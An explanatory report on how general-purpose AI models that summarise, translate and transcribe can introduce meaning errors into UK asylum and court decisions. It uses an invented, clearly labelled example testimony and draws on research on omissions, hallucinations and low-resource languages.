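# Semantic errors by general-purpose AI models in high-risk decisions at borders and in courts

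## How general-purpose models came to inform asylum, border and court decisions

General-purpose AI models are computer programs that can translate, summarise, search and draft text on almost any subject. Over the past few years, officials and judges have begun to use them in work that leads to high-risk decisions, meaning official decisions that can seriously affect a person's rights, liberty or safety. Examples include whether to grant asylum (a state's protection for someone who would face persecution at home), issue a visa or convict a defendant. Statutes such as the EU's AI Act have their own definitions of "high risk". In the British uses described below, a person still makes the decision, using some text that the model supplies.

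### Language models and prompts

A language model computes how likely each possible word, or piece of a word, is to come next in a text. To produce an answer, it picks one of the likely pieces, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. Its developers set its billions of internal numbers by training it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and then on examples of instructions and good replies. They do not have to program it separately for French or contract law. A language model is general-purpose when its developers train it for a wide range of tasks rather than a single stated use.

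*Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes general-purpose models from older, task-specific AI by their "degree of freedom in output", the number of values that can vary independently in the output for a given input. A classifier that sorts visa forms into two piles has very little freedom. An extractive summariser, which copies sentences out of a document, has more, but the document's length limits it. A general-purpose model writes new sentences, and the range of things they can mean is practically unlimited. In one of the paper's examples, a rule-based translator turns a Hungarian sentence with a genderless pronoun into "He/She is a doctor", while a neural one gives "He is a doctor". The example is a constructed illustration, not a measurement. The division is also less clear than the paper suggests, since a neural system built only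 for translation has the same freedom. This freedom matters to a caseworker or a judge because the new text can be fluent whether or not it matches the original.

Ten years ago, an agency that wanted an asylum summariser would have had to collect a large set of interview transcripts, pay people to write good summaries of them, train a system on the pairs and measure its results on further transcripts. With a general-purpose model, it can skip most of this. It rents access through a cloud service and writes a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language (summarise this interview in two pages, put the events in date order, state what the person fears). Software sends the prompt and the transcript to the model. Where the answer has to come from a large collection, such as a government's notes on conditions in other countries, a search component first finds passages that look relevant and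 adds them to the prompt. None of this changes the numbers inside the model. Building a task-specific system required examples of correct work, which the agency could also use for testing. Writing a prompt doesn't require such examples, so the agency has to make a separate decision to test the model.

Britain's Home Office, the interior ministry, has two AI tools for asylum cases, one that summarises interviews and one that searches country information. According to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 investigation by the campaign group Open Rights Group, both run on GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024, and the department has not published the prompts that govern the summaries. The Department for Transport uses Google's Gemini models to sort the public's replies to consultations into themes. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how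 its AI system avoids bias* describes a fairly careful design, in which several models vote on each reply and staff review the themes. The tool was still systematically less accurate for certain demographic groups, and its evaluators warned that a model may do worse on replies in poor English. Such errors matter far more in an asylum interview than in a comment about driving tests. Maham and Küspert (2023), in *Governing General Purpose AI*, had already pointed out that applications often inherit the risks of the underlying model, so one shortcoming can spread to thousands of systems.

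### An asylum claim, step by step

The substantive part of a British asylum claim begins with an interview. A Home Office caseworker asks the claimant, usually through an interpreter, what happened to them and what they fear if they return. A model could translate the interview or transcribe the recording.

The written record of an asylum interview can run to 50 pages or more, according to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), and the caseworker may have to refamiliarise themselves with it before deciding. The summary tool is used at this step. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that claimants may correct the record but do not see the summary that a model makes from it.

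The caseworker then checks the Home Office's policy notes for conditions in the claimant's country. A model may search these notes and summarise what it retrieves. Next, the caseworker judges whether the account is credible and whether the person would be at risk on return, and writes a letter giving reasons for the decision. A model could draft the letter, though the Home Office does not permit its staff to use a general assistant for this.

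A refused claimant can usually appeal to a tribunal, where a judge looks at the case afresh and may receive new evidence. Lee's *AA v SOSHD* (2026) discusses an appeal in which the tribunal had to decide what weight to give a witness letter translated with ChatGPT. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* describes training materials that encourage immigration judges to use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot, a general-purpose assistant, to outline cases, summarise the parties' bundles of evidence and build timelines.

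So a claimant's words may pass through an interpreter, a transcript, a summary, a decision letter and a bundle summary before the last judge considers them. This is harder to tolerate in asylum cases than in the many areas of law where documents or physical evidence would support the case. External evidence is scarce in asylum cases, and as Verfassungsblog's *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (2025) explains, the outcome therefore depends disproportionately on testimony and its credibility. Visa applications and border interviews follow a shorter version of the same chain, sometimes with no appeal.

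### A court case, step by step

Courts decide cases on evidence such as documents, witness statements and what people say in the hearing. A model may translate a foreign document or transcribe speech. In a June 2026 release, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the Ministry of Justice announced a pilot in the immigration and asylum tribunals of a tool that judges can use to transcribe their case notes.

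The court finds the facts from the evidence by deciding whose account to accept on each disputed point. At this stage, a model may summarise the file, put events in order or list what the parties disagree about. The court then interprets the law, working out what a statute or an earlier judgment means and how it applies to the facts. A model may search for authorities or propose a reading of a disputed phrase. Finally, the judge writes a judgment, and a model may fill in a template or draft passages. Immigration judges may also use Copilot to check whether a draft decision leaves out matters the parties raised.

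Much of the model-written text in a court file comes from the parties. Baroness Carr, the most senior judge in England and Wales, told a parliamentary committee that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from people without lawyers shorter and easier to digest than unaided ones (Legal Cheek, *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions*, 2026). Judges have been more critical of lawyers' use of AI. Britain's senior immigration tribunal warned of the dangers of non-specialist AI in legal research, but accepted that lawyers could use closed tools such as Copilot for tasks like summarising (Mondaq, *Upper Tribunal Observes That Uploading Confidential Documents Into Open-source AI Tools*). The tribunal accepted these tools on confidentiality grounds and did not settle whether their summaries are accurate.

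### Why agencies adopt the tools

Asylum systems and courts usually turn to general-purpose models because of backlogs. In July 2024 nearly 119,000 people in Britain were waiting for a first decision on an asylum claim, and the state was paying up to £9 million a day for hotels to house claimants. The Home Office's *How the government has gripped the migration system in 6 charts* (2026) puts the number waiting at 41,000 by November 2026. Some of the backlog has moved to appeals. *UK asylum appeals backlog climbs to new record high* (Jones, 2026) reports 90,341 pending appeals at the end of June 2026, up from 5,209 six years earlier, and an average wait of 72 weeks. The faster pace of first decisions probably explains much of the latest rise. The Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales, had 80,200 open cases at the end of 2025, and Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI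 legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* links the government's planned research and case-analysis assistants to that backlog.

American immigration courts, which belong to the Justice Department rather than the independent judiciary, are under even more strain. Univision's *Sólo el 1.6% de los nuevos casos presentados en los tribunales* (2026) cites a count by Syracuse University researchers of 3.38 million pending cases at the end of 2025, 2.34 million of them involving asylum. EOIR (2026), the agency that runs these courts, reports a record of nearly 974,000 completed cases in fiscal 2026. AP's *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (2026) describes a judge in Harlingen, Texas, who had about 90 cases on her list for a single day, most of which took less than five minutes. One man had filed more than 1,500 pages of evidence. These were preliminary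 hearings, where a judge mostly sets dates and deadlines, but somebody eventually has to get through those pages, and a machine that condenses them has obvious appeal.

The British government spent £4.36 billion on asylum in 2025/26, according to Eastern Eye's *Asylum hotel use halves as Shabana Mahmood hails migration progress* (2026), and every week that a claimant waits in state accommodation adds to the cost. A shortage of interpreters can also cause delays, at least in principle, because a hearing in a language with few qualified interpreters has to wait for one, whereas translation software is available at once.

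In its pilots, the Home Office measured savings of 23 minutes per case from the interview summary tool and 37 from the country search tool. If both savings held for all 96,000 claims the department decided in the past year, they would free about 96,000 hours, or the work of about sixty full-time staff. That would be useful, but the pilots were small and relied on caseworkers' own logs. The saving is also modest compared with the department's staff turnover. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) records that 882 decision-makers left between April 2024 and May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job. New decision-makers spend the most time looking for country information, so they stand to gain most from a search tool, but they are presumably also the least likely to notice when its answer is wrong.

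Some staff have also adopted AI tools on their own. In July 2025, the independent inspectorate of borders and immigration surveyed decision-makers, and 38 of the 252 who answered said they had used AI tools other than the two official ones in interviews or decisions. Inspectors found evidence that staff had used ChatGPT and Copilot inappropriately in asylum interviews and decision letters. Managers told the inspectors that they had dealt with these instances.

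### Informing a decision and making one

In every official use described so far, the model informs a decision, meaning that an official receives its output and then decides. A model would itself decide if its output took effect without an official's own judgment, for example if a system rejected an application and nobody looked at it. The institutions insist that officials make the decisions. The Home Office calls its tools an aid that cannot replace any part of the decision. Baroness Carr spoke of "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". Immigration judges have instructions not to use Copilot for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their rulings.

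The distinction matters for accountability, because a named person always has to give reasons and can be corrected by a higher court, but it protects against error less than it seems to. Eastern Eye reports that judges can have the tool list the disputed issues in a case and then carry that list into the template for the decision. If the tool leaves an issue off the list, the judge may never decide it, even though drawing up the list is not itself judging. In a legal opinion commissioned by the Open Rights Group, lawyers make the same argument about the asylum tools. In the passage quoted by EIN, an immigration law information service, they stress that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider" and do more than index existing text. An index sends the official to the source text, but an official who has a summary can skip the source and probably will on a busy day.

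The caseworkers the Home Office interviewed after its pilot did not think the summaries had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence, because people are bad at recognizing what has influenced their judgment, and a reader cannot tell from a summary alone that a fact is missing.

### The claim, and the human process it concerns

Critics of these tools claim that a model nobody designed or tested for such work can cause serious harm when it misreads something. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) attributes the risk to training data, much of which comes from English-language, Western sources. The Home Office uses the resulting models on interviews with people whose first language is not English. This mechanism is plausible, but the group campaigns against the tools and its argument does not measure how often they make errors. "Untested" also overstates the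 British case, since the Home Office did run pilots, whatever their merits. The claim holds only if models misread this kind of material often enough to matter, and if officials and judges miss some misreadings that change the result.

Asylum decision-making produces many errors even without AI models. Tuckett's inspectors calculated from the Home Office's own quality scores that 54% of sampled asylum decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025 (the department's analysis gave 62%). Another 40% had significant faults but probably the right outcome, and 6% were rated "unsatisfactory and wrong". Errors occur in grants as well as refusals. An internal team sampled 47 grants of asylum and found that 37 lacked enough evidence for a decision, though this was one limited exercise. Caseworkers had two hours for an interview, with short extensions on approval, and more than four in five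 of those who gave a view said that this was too little. The Home Office replies that a newer approach allows up to three hours. Inspectors also found case files in which interviewers had asked claimants to keep their answers short and had not explored material facts, so those facts were missing before any software processed the record.

According to Jones's figures, 39% of asylum appeals succeeded between April and June 2026. This is not the error rate for all refusals, because only contested refusals reach a tribunal and the judge may have evidence that the caseworker lacked. Still, studies in several countries have tied asylum outcomes so closely to the identity of the judge that scholars speak of "refugee roulette". Verfassungsblog argues that software might reduce this arbitrariness, for instance by finding translation errors that led to a refusal, but also that human decisions vary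 too much to be a reliable standard for judging a machine's.

That last difficulty applies to a model that predicts who deserves protection, but much less to one that summarises or translates. Nobody may ever know whether a man would have been arrested on his return. But if he said that the police came to his house twice and the summary records only one visit, anyone with the transcript can find the error.

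## What a semantic error is, and what it is not

A summary that leaves out one of the police visits contains a semantic error because its meaning differs from that of the source text, which is the original testimony, document or law the model worked from. The model may have changed, dropped or added something. Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a widely used typology of translation errors hosted by the web standards body W3C, treats what it calls accuracy in the same way, because an evaluator can assess it only by comparing the translation with its source.

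*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) divides translation errors into semantic errors, which affect meaning, and non-semantic errors, which affect form. Bad grammar and clumsy style belong to the second group.

Some differences in meaning are not errors. Popov and colleagues told their annotators not to mark an error when a Russian translation left out the second mention of "gene-environment interaction", because the repetition added nothing. A summary leaves out most of its source by design. An output contains a semantic error if a careful reader would come away with a different understanding of the source on a point the output was supposed to convey. A translation is supposed to convey nearly everything in the source, while what a summary should convey depends on its purpose.

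The definition applies to people as well as machines. When professional linguists scored English-to-Russian translations for Popov and colleagues, they rated two machine systems slightly above the human translation on accuracy (83.7 and 82.4 out of 100, against 80.8). Russian is a well-resourced language, though, and the texts included news stories and social media posts.

### A worked passage

The following testimony is invented. A man is explaining in Spanish why he fled his country, and the original wording appears where it matters.

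> In March two policemen came to my brother's house looking for me. In April I spoke at the teachers' strike, and in May they came back and beat my brother. They told him that next time they would take me away. I think one of them was from military intelligence, but I am not sure. Then a summons came from the *fiscalía* (the prosecutor's office), and I didn't go, because *me la tenían jurada* (they had it in for me). My brother gave the summons to our cousin *antes de que saliera del país* (before I left the country, or before the cousin left it).

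Here is a fluent English summary with one error of each main type.

> In March two armed policemen came to his brother's house looking for the claimant. In May they came back and beat the claimant, who spoke at the teachers' strike the following month. One of the policemen was from military intelligence. A summons then arrived from the tax office, but the claimant did not go because they had sworn it to him. His brother gave the summons to a cousin, who later left the country.

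| Type of error | Testimony | Summary | Material? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The police threatened to take him away | No mention of a threat | Yes. It is his most direct evidence of what awaits him |
| Addition | Two policemen | Two armed policemen | Probably not |
| Wrong person | They beat his brother | They beat him | Yes. His later accounts will seem to contradict it |
| Wrong order | He spoke at the strike, then the beating followed | The beating came first | Yes. The apparent motive disappears |
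| Lost hedge | He thinks one was from intelligence | One was from intelligence | Possibly, if he is later less certain |
| Literal idiom | They had it in for him | They had sworn it to him | Probably not, since the odd wording invites a question |
| Wrong sense of a legal term | Prosecutor's office | Tax office | Yes. A criminal matter becomes a tax matter |
| Ambiguity settled without notice | He or the cousin left | The cousin left | Possibly. A caseworker may ask why the cousin has not sent the summons |

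The order of events matters because a refugee must fear persecution for a particular reason, such as political opinion. If the man spoke at the strike only after the beating, the police could not have been punishing him for the speech. The wrong-person error at first makes his claim look stronger and might help him win protection on a false basis. But if he later tells a judge that the police beat his brother, he will seem to have changed his story.

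Losing a negation ("I went" for "I didn't go") is the same kind of error as losing a hedge, since both change how far the speaker commits to a statement. Specia's *Critical error categories and examples*, a set of guidelines for professional translators, puts them in one category and gives the example of "possibly" changed to "with certainty".

Only the idiom looks wrong on the page. Popov and colleagues give omission its own category because, unlike an untranslated phrase, it leaves nothing for the reader to notice. In live conversation, this problem extends to every type of error. Verfassungsblog's *Navigating Technologies in Asylum Procedures in Austria* (2025) points out that mistakes in automated translation can pass entirely unnoticed when the two sides share no language.

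### When an error is material

A material error is an error on a point that could change the outcome of the decision. Courts had to work out what "could" means long before AI, because human interpreters make the same mistakes. In *SZRMQ v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2013), the Federal Court of Australia heard the appeal of a Sri Lankan man who relied on eight errors by the Tamil interpreter at his asylum review. He had admitted making "a wrong statement" earlier in the process, but the interpreter said that somebody had given him wrong information, which made an admission sound like an excuse. He also said that a naval officer had helped his family for money, and the interpreter translated this as a denial of any bribe.

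The man did not have to prove that an error had caused his refusal. Justice Robertson, with the chief justice agreeing, considered whether the errors, singly or together, concerned a matter of significance or potential significance to the case. He added that a court cannot judge this from the written reasons alone, since the person who wrote them did not know about the errors. The chief justice said it will often be impossible to show what a decision-maker would have done with the right information, especially where the decision depends on whether the claimant is believable.

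The man still lost, by two judges to one. One of the interpreter's errors was to omit his remark that there was "no search warrant" for him, but the interpreter had conveyed the main point, that the government did not suspect him at the time. The dissenting judge accepted that no error had demonstrably affected a finding. He would have allowed the appeal because the errors were so numerous, and so spread across the whole interview, that nobody could see the hearing as fair. His worry is reasonable, and it means that counting only material errors can understate the damage to a procedure.

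### Faithfulness and factual truth

Researchers who study summaries distinguish faithfulness from factuality. A faithful output is consistent with its source, while a factual one is true of the world. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, used the distinction to examine one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One model, summarising an article about the race for London mayor, added that the election was in 2016. The year was correct but did not appear in the article, so the addition was factual but not faithful. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopts the same distinction and notes that some researchers lose it by using "factual" to mean "consistent with the source".

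The word "armed" in the invented summary is unfaithful even if the policemen did carry guns. If the man made up the whole story, an accurate summary of it would still be faithful, even though the story is false. An asylum caseworker needs a faithful summary because the caseworker's job is to decide whether the story is true.

Maynez and colleagues argued that a model may add background knowledge if this makes the summary better and keeps it factual. This is sensible for news but dangerous for testimony. Suppose a claimant dates a famous protest to April and every newspaper dates it to March. A model that corrected the date without saying so would make the summary more factual, but it would also remove a discrepancy that the caseworker ought to see and the claimant ought to have a chance to explain. With country information, the opposite can happen when a model faithfully summarises a policy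 note that is two years out of date. The caseworker then has a false picture because of an error in the note, not in the summary.

Unfaithful sentences have become much rarer since 2020, when Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in more than 70% of the summaries they examined. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found that about 6% of the sentences in GPT-5's summaries were unfaithful, compared with 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 32% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model. None of these figures comes from asylum interviews or includes omissions.

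### Four things that are not semantic errors

Fabrication is output that corresponds to nothing real. *HAD* (2025), a taxonomy of model errors, has a category for names, objects and concepts with no real-world basis. If a lawyer asks a model for precedents and receives a case that no court decided, there is no source text to compare it with. The fault is that the case does not exist, which a search of a legal database will show. To find a swapped pronoun, someone has to check the transcript. The two problems overlap when a summary mentions a medical report that the claimant never described and no doctor wrote. Many papers call both of them hallucination, and *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the field is still working out its categories.

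Speech-recognition errors arise before the model receives the text. If software transcribes "fifty" as "fifteen" and a model then summarises the transcript correctly, the summary is faithful to a faulty input. The claimant suffers whichever component made the error, so an agency has to compare the summary with the transcript, to find out which component failed, and with the recording, to find out whether it preserves what the claimant said. *Cross-Lingual Conversational Speech Summarization with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a chain of speech recognition, translation and summarisation whose summaries scored at most 10% lower than those made from human translations. The results do not show whether the earlier errors did little harm or the metric failed to register it. Some newer models translate speech directly, without a transcript, so their output can only be compared with the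 recording.

A model can be biased without making a semantic error. For example, it might rate an Eritrean's account as less credible than a similar one from a Ukrainian, despite fully understanding both. But bias can also cause semantic errors. If a model writes "he alleges" for men of one nationality and "he states" for men of another, when all of them simply said something, it has added doubt that was not in the source.

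People can also reasonably disagree about what a text means. Ding and colleagues discuss a news report in which Turkey insisted that a Russian jet had ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", which a summary changed to "Syrian airspace". Annotators on an earlier project had all marked this as an error, but Ding and colleagues classed it as ambiguous because "its" can be read in more than one way. When a source supports two readings, choosing one is not a mistranslation, but hiding the choice from a reader who might have chosen differently is an error. A model can avoid this by keeping the ambiguity or pointing it out. Fewer than 1% of the sentences in Ding and colleagues' collection were ambiguous in this way, but the share is probably higher in testimony, which is less tidy than edited news.

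### Hard cases for the definition

If we corrected every other error in the invented summary and left out only the threat, every sentence would be true to the testimony, but the caseworker still wouldn't learn that the police said they would take the man away. By the reader's test this omission is clearly a semantic error, but common methods of checking would pass the summary. Ding and colleagues count a sentence as supported when the source document logically implies it. The evaluation prompt in *Averaging Bias* (2026) likewise has a model judge one summary sentence at a time against the source. Both methods check only what the summary says, so they miss omissions, which can be found only by looking for facts in the source that the summary does not convey. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces instructions, in actual use, that told an AI judge of medical notes not to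 flag missing information.

According to *OmitEHR* (2026), evaluations now find that omission is the most frequent failure in AI-written summaries of patient records. In the translations that Popov and colleagues studied, however, mistranslations were about seven times as frequent as omissions. Unlike a translator, who works through every sentence, a summariser has to choose what to include.

That choice complicates the definition. Checking each fact in the source against the summary turns up hundreds of missing facts, nearly all of them left out for good reason, so someone has to decide which ones belonged. A revised version of the medical judge's instructions covered findings, drugs, allergies and warning signs that were in the transcript, mattered to the patient's care and were absent from the note. The asylum equivalent would be a fact that the claimant stated and that bears on the claim.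 A reviewer therefore has to judge what is material to identify an omission in a summary, but can identify one in a translation without making that judgment.

Legal terms cause a different problem. French law has a step called *mise en examen*, in which an investigating judge formally places someone under investigation based on serious or consistent evidence. English law has no such step, and the nearest common word is "charged". An English judge who reads that a man "was charged" in Paris may conclude that a prosecutor has decided to put him on trial, which may never happen. Krallmann writes in *When Legal AI Sounds Right But Fails Across Borders*, "Terms can be translated correctly and still mislead". The article was sponsored, and he runs a company that sells legal data to fix this problem, but lawyers who work across borders have long known about it.

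Experts classify such cases differently. Popov and colleagues treat wrong terminology as mistranslation because, in their view, a term either distorts the meaning or doesn't. Prieto Ramos (2023), in *Framework for Translation Quality Metrics*, which he developed for legal translation in international institutions, judges wording by whether it is adequate for its purpose. The reader's test leads to a mixture of the two approaches. "Charged" is a semantic error where the reader will rely on what the word implies in English law, as in an extradition case that depends on how far the French proceedings have gone, but it is good enough in a list of the documents in the file. A translator or model can avoid the problem by keeping the French term and adding a short explanation.

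The definition works least well where competent readers disagree about the law itself. Suppose a by-law bans vehicles from a park. Lawyers can argue both ways about bicycles, so a model that answers "bicycles are banned" takes one side of a dispute rather than misreading the text. If it presents that answer as the only possible one, it resolves an ambiguity without disclosing it. If it overlooks a clause that exempts bicycles, it makes an ordinary omission. Sometimes there is no source text, so faithfulness is not at issue. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes how an American judge asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "toboggan" and was given only the sled meaning, although in some regions the word also means a knitted cap. That answer was an incomplete account of English usage.

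### Whether severity belongs to the error or to its use

W3C's *MQM Terminology* lists severity as one of an error's three defining attributes, along with type and root cause. This is useful in practice because people who compare translation systems need to grade thousands of errors without knowing who will read each sentence, and some errors, such as a reversed meaning, are serious in almost any context.

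But the usual scales measure how readable a translation is, which matters little in an asylum decision. *Beyond Literal Mapping* (2026) reproduces a prompt that has a language model grade translation errors as critical if they inhibit comprehension, major if they disrupt the flow and minor if they do neither. Read literally, this makes "they beat the claimant" a minor error, because the sentence is clear. Specia's guidelines for detecting critical errors expressly exclude the change from "Just noticed this" to "We have just noticed this". That is reasonable for most messages, but in an asylum interview "we" introduces a second witness, and the caseworker may well ask why that person has not given evidence.

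Many of these scales already take into account how a text will be used. Specia counts a change from 20 kilometres to 20 miles as critical because it gives a driver wrong directions. *Languages Still Left Behind* (2025) defines a critical error as one that makes the content "unfit for use", which means little unless the use is specified. Prieto Ramos states explicitly that an error's impact varies with the text's context and purpose, and that even a punctuation mark can be critical in a sensitive passage.

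*Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) gives two examples from school mathematics. Human translators had changed a discount on "every second glass" to one on "each additional glass" in German, and in another problem had changed Tuesday to Thursday. A customer would soon clear up the first mistake at the till, but in the maths problem it changed the answer. Similarly, it does no harm if a tourist tells a hotel clerk that he arrived on Thursday instead of Tuesday. But if the summary of a claimant's case moves a police visit from Tuesday to Thursday, and he flew out on Wednesday, he appears to have invented the visit.

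The severity of an error therefore depends on how the text is used, as well as on the type of error. Type helps an evaluator judge severity, because a lost negation is more likely to be material than an added adjective, but it is not enough on its own. Severity can also change as documents are added to the case file. In the invented summary, the word "armed" is harmless on the day the model writes it. Six months later, the man's brother sends a statement that the two policemen carried no weapons, and the tribunal now sees a contradiction between the brothers, although their own accounts do not conflict.

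## Why general-purpose models misread testimony and legal text

In the invented testimony, the man never said that the policemen carried guns. A model might still add the word "armed", because "armed" and "policemen" often appear together in accounts of police raids. The model computes how likely each next word is from both the source text in the prompt and patterns learned in training. The source text usually has more influence, but when it is garbled, unusual or short on detail, the training patterns count for more, and the output becomes more like what people generally write about such events.

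The same drift can affect legal text. Suppose nearly all notices of a certain kind allow fourteen days for an appeal, but one allows ten. A good model will normally copy "ten" correctly, but what it learned from the other notices makes it more likely to write "fourteen".

### Gaps filled with likely words

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, reviewers counted 15 cases in which GPT-4's summary filled in a redacted passage of the hospital notes, for instance with "headache". That is a sensible guess about an emergency patient, so a reader would have no reason to question it. In 11 cases, GPT-4 added follow-up arrangements that the notes did not mention.

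Speech-recognition software can also add words that nobody said, because a recording may contain stretches with nothing to transcribe. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, predicts each word from the sound and the words it has already written. For *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran 13,140 short clips through it in the spring of 2023. The clips came from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The researchers transcribed the clips twice, picked out those where the two transcripts differed and ran longer than the real speech, and checked them by hand.

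About 1.4% of the transcriptions contained invented passages, and 38% of these were harmful. One speaker said that a boy was going to take an umbrella, and the transcript added a "terror knife" and the killing of a number of people. Other transcripts ended with "Thank you for watching!", a phrase from online videos. The method misses any invented passage that appeared in both transcriptions of a recording, so the true rate was probably higher.

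Whisper invented text in 1.7% of clips from speakers with aphasia, compared with 1.2% of clips from other speakers. Silence or very weak speech made up 41% of the recordings of speakers with aphasia and 15% of the rest, and Whisper invented text more often when pauses were longer. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers could face the same problem. Asylum interviews contain many pauses, as people search for words, wait for the interpreter or become upset.

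Text that a model invents can also change who is related to whom in a transcript. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 conversations. In one, a woman was describing her mother's death, and the transcript added "My wife, whom I loved so much".

### Choices the reader never sees

The Persian pronoun *u* means both "he" and "she". Suppose an Iranian woman tells an interviewer about her partner, and the model gives "he" a likelihood of 80% and "she" 20%. It writes "he", and the translation doesn't show that there was a 20% chance of "she". The model then generates the following sentences from text that already contains "he", so the partner stays male throughout. If the woman fled because her partner was a woman, the translation reads well but leaves out the reason for her claim.

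Word order and punctuation cause similar trouble in statutes. For example, an invented rule might let officers detain anyone "who has no papers or refuses to give a name and is likely to abscond". The condition "is likely to abscond" may apply to both groups or only to the second. Summarizing the rule in plain English requires choosing one reading, and someone who reads "people without papers may be detained" won't know that lawyers could argue for the other.

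### Languages with little training data

A model learns what a word means from the contexts in which it appears. A common English word appears in millions of contexts, but a word in Tigrinya or Dinka may appear in only a few dozen, so the model has to rely more on what it learned from English and other large languages. The Pashto word *tarbur* means a cousin on the father's side, but it can also mean a rival, since such cousins often compete for the same land. A man who says he fears his *tarbur* is describing a familiar kind of feud, but the English translation, "he fears his cousin," sounds odd. Dates can mislead too. The Ethiopian calendar runs seven to eight years behind the Western one, so an arrest "in 2008" may have happened in 2015 or 2016. Human interpreters also make these mistakes, but a good interpreter knows to ask the speaker for clarification.

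*Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's and Microsoft's translation services and several general-purpose models on 36 languages, using sentences about the pandemic. The table gives some of their scores for translation into English. The measure, chrF++, runs from 0 to 100 and counts how many letter sequences and words a translation shares with a human one.

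| Language | GPT-4o | GPT-5.4 | Best system tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American Spanish | 74.1 | 74.9 | 75.2 (Microsoft) |
| Persian | 64.3 | 66.2 | 67.6 (Google) |
| Amharic | 51.4 | 60.7 | 61.1 (Gemini) |
| Sorani Kurdish | 41.8 | 49.5 | 60.7 (Gemini) |
| Ethiopian Tigrinya | 36.6 | 56.8 | 56.8 (GPT-5.4) |

The newer model improved most where the older one was weakest. For about half of the languages that aid groups had prioritized, its translations into English still fell short of the standard Bansal and colleagues set for usability. That standard is low for asylum work, because a translation can meet it by being understandable even if some dates and names are wrong.

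Translation out of English is harder, which matters when a model translates an official's questions for a claimant. GPT-5.4 scored 31.5 when translating into Amharic, and its score for Persian was slightly below GPT-4o's. When asked for Kurmanji, the most widely spoken Kurdish language, it wrote Sorani instead.

Overlap with a human translation is a crude measure of meaning. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) instead had models translate 200 English texts through chains of four languages and back into English, and a separate model graded whether the meaning had survived. Google's Gemini 3 Flash passed 97% of the time on chains of well-resourced languages, but only 59% on the two chains that included languages such as Hausa, Amharic, Quechua and Guarani. The next best model passed 32% of the time on those two. Weaknesses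 compound over five translations, so these are not error rates for a single translation. The models' average pass rate was also much lower for slang and idiom (31%) than for plain statements (62%), which matters for testimony because people telling their own story rarely speak as formally as a textbook.

*Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (2026), by contrast, compared four leading models across eight languages and found that they preserved meaning equally well in the low-resource ones. It relied on automatic measures, including translation back into English. The results probably differ partly because "low-resource" covers languages with very different amounts of text, and partly because medical documents use more standard phrasing than slang does. An agency that needs a model for Tigrinya learns little from a good result in another low-resource language.

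### Long transcripts

For each word it writes, a language model divides a fixed total of weight among all the earlier pieces of text. In a 50-page transcript, one sentence shares that weight with thousands of others. Models also tend to draw more on the beginning and end of a long text than on the middle. A man might say on page 3 that the police released him, and on page 26 that they did so only after he agreed to inform on his friends. A summary that includes only the first statement makes the police sound lenient.

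*ARC* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) measured what models leave out when they summarize long legal opinions. Its Canadian cases averaged about 4,400 words, and one ran to nearly 63,000. Sentences that set out the issues, reasons and conclusions made up 8% of the text but two-thirds of the human-written summaries. The study split this key content into single facts and used a model to check whether each fact appeared in summaries by eight open models. On a sample of 100 cases, the best model covered 68% of the facts and the worst 45%. The human summaries, which served as the upper limit, covered 99%. Coverage also depended on where an argument appeared in the document.

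These were small models, far behind the best available even in 2025, and the checking model's scores agreed only moderately with legal experts' scores. The results are most relevant to an agency that wants to run a small model on its own computers.

### Deciding what matters

Even a model that used every page equally would have to leave most of the material out of a summary. Unless the prompt lists what an asylum caseworker needs, the model includes what summaries in its training data usually contain. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* found that software for writing up doctors' appointments most often left out patients' social circumstances and worries, normal findings, and symptoms that patients had reported. A doctor can often manage without some of these, but in an asylum interview the applicant's worries may be the claim itself. The equivalent of a normal finding is a statement that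 something did not happen, such as "they never asked me for money".

The best measurements of these errors come from medicine. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave feedback on 147 AI-written chart summaries. According to *OmitEHR*, they flagged 46 omissions and only five inventions. One invention was a small but dangerous change to the description of a narrowed heart valve, from "moderate" to "severe".

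*OmitEHR* also tested how well Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model of 2025, summarized 25 hospital stays. Software flagged sentences in the records that looked important but were missing from the summary, and two doctors reviewed them. They confirmed an average of 5.6 meaningful omissions per summary, including those that only one doctor confirmed. The figure therefore partly reflects how much experts differ about what belongs in a summary.

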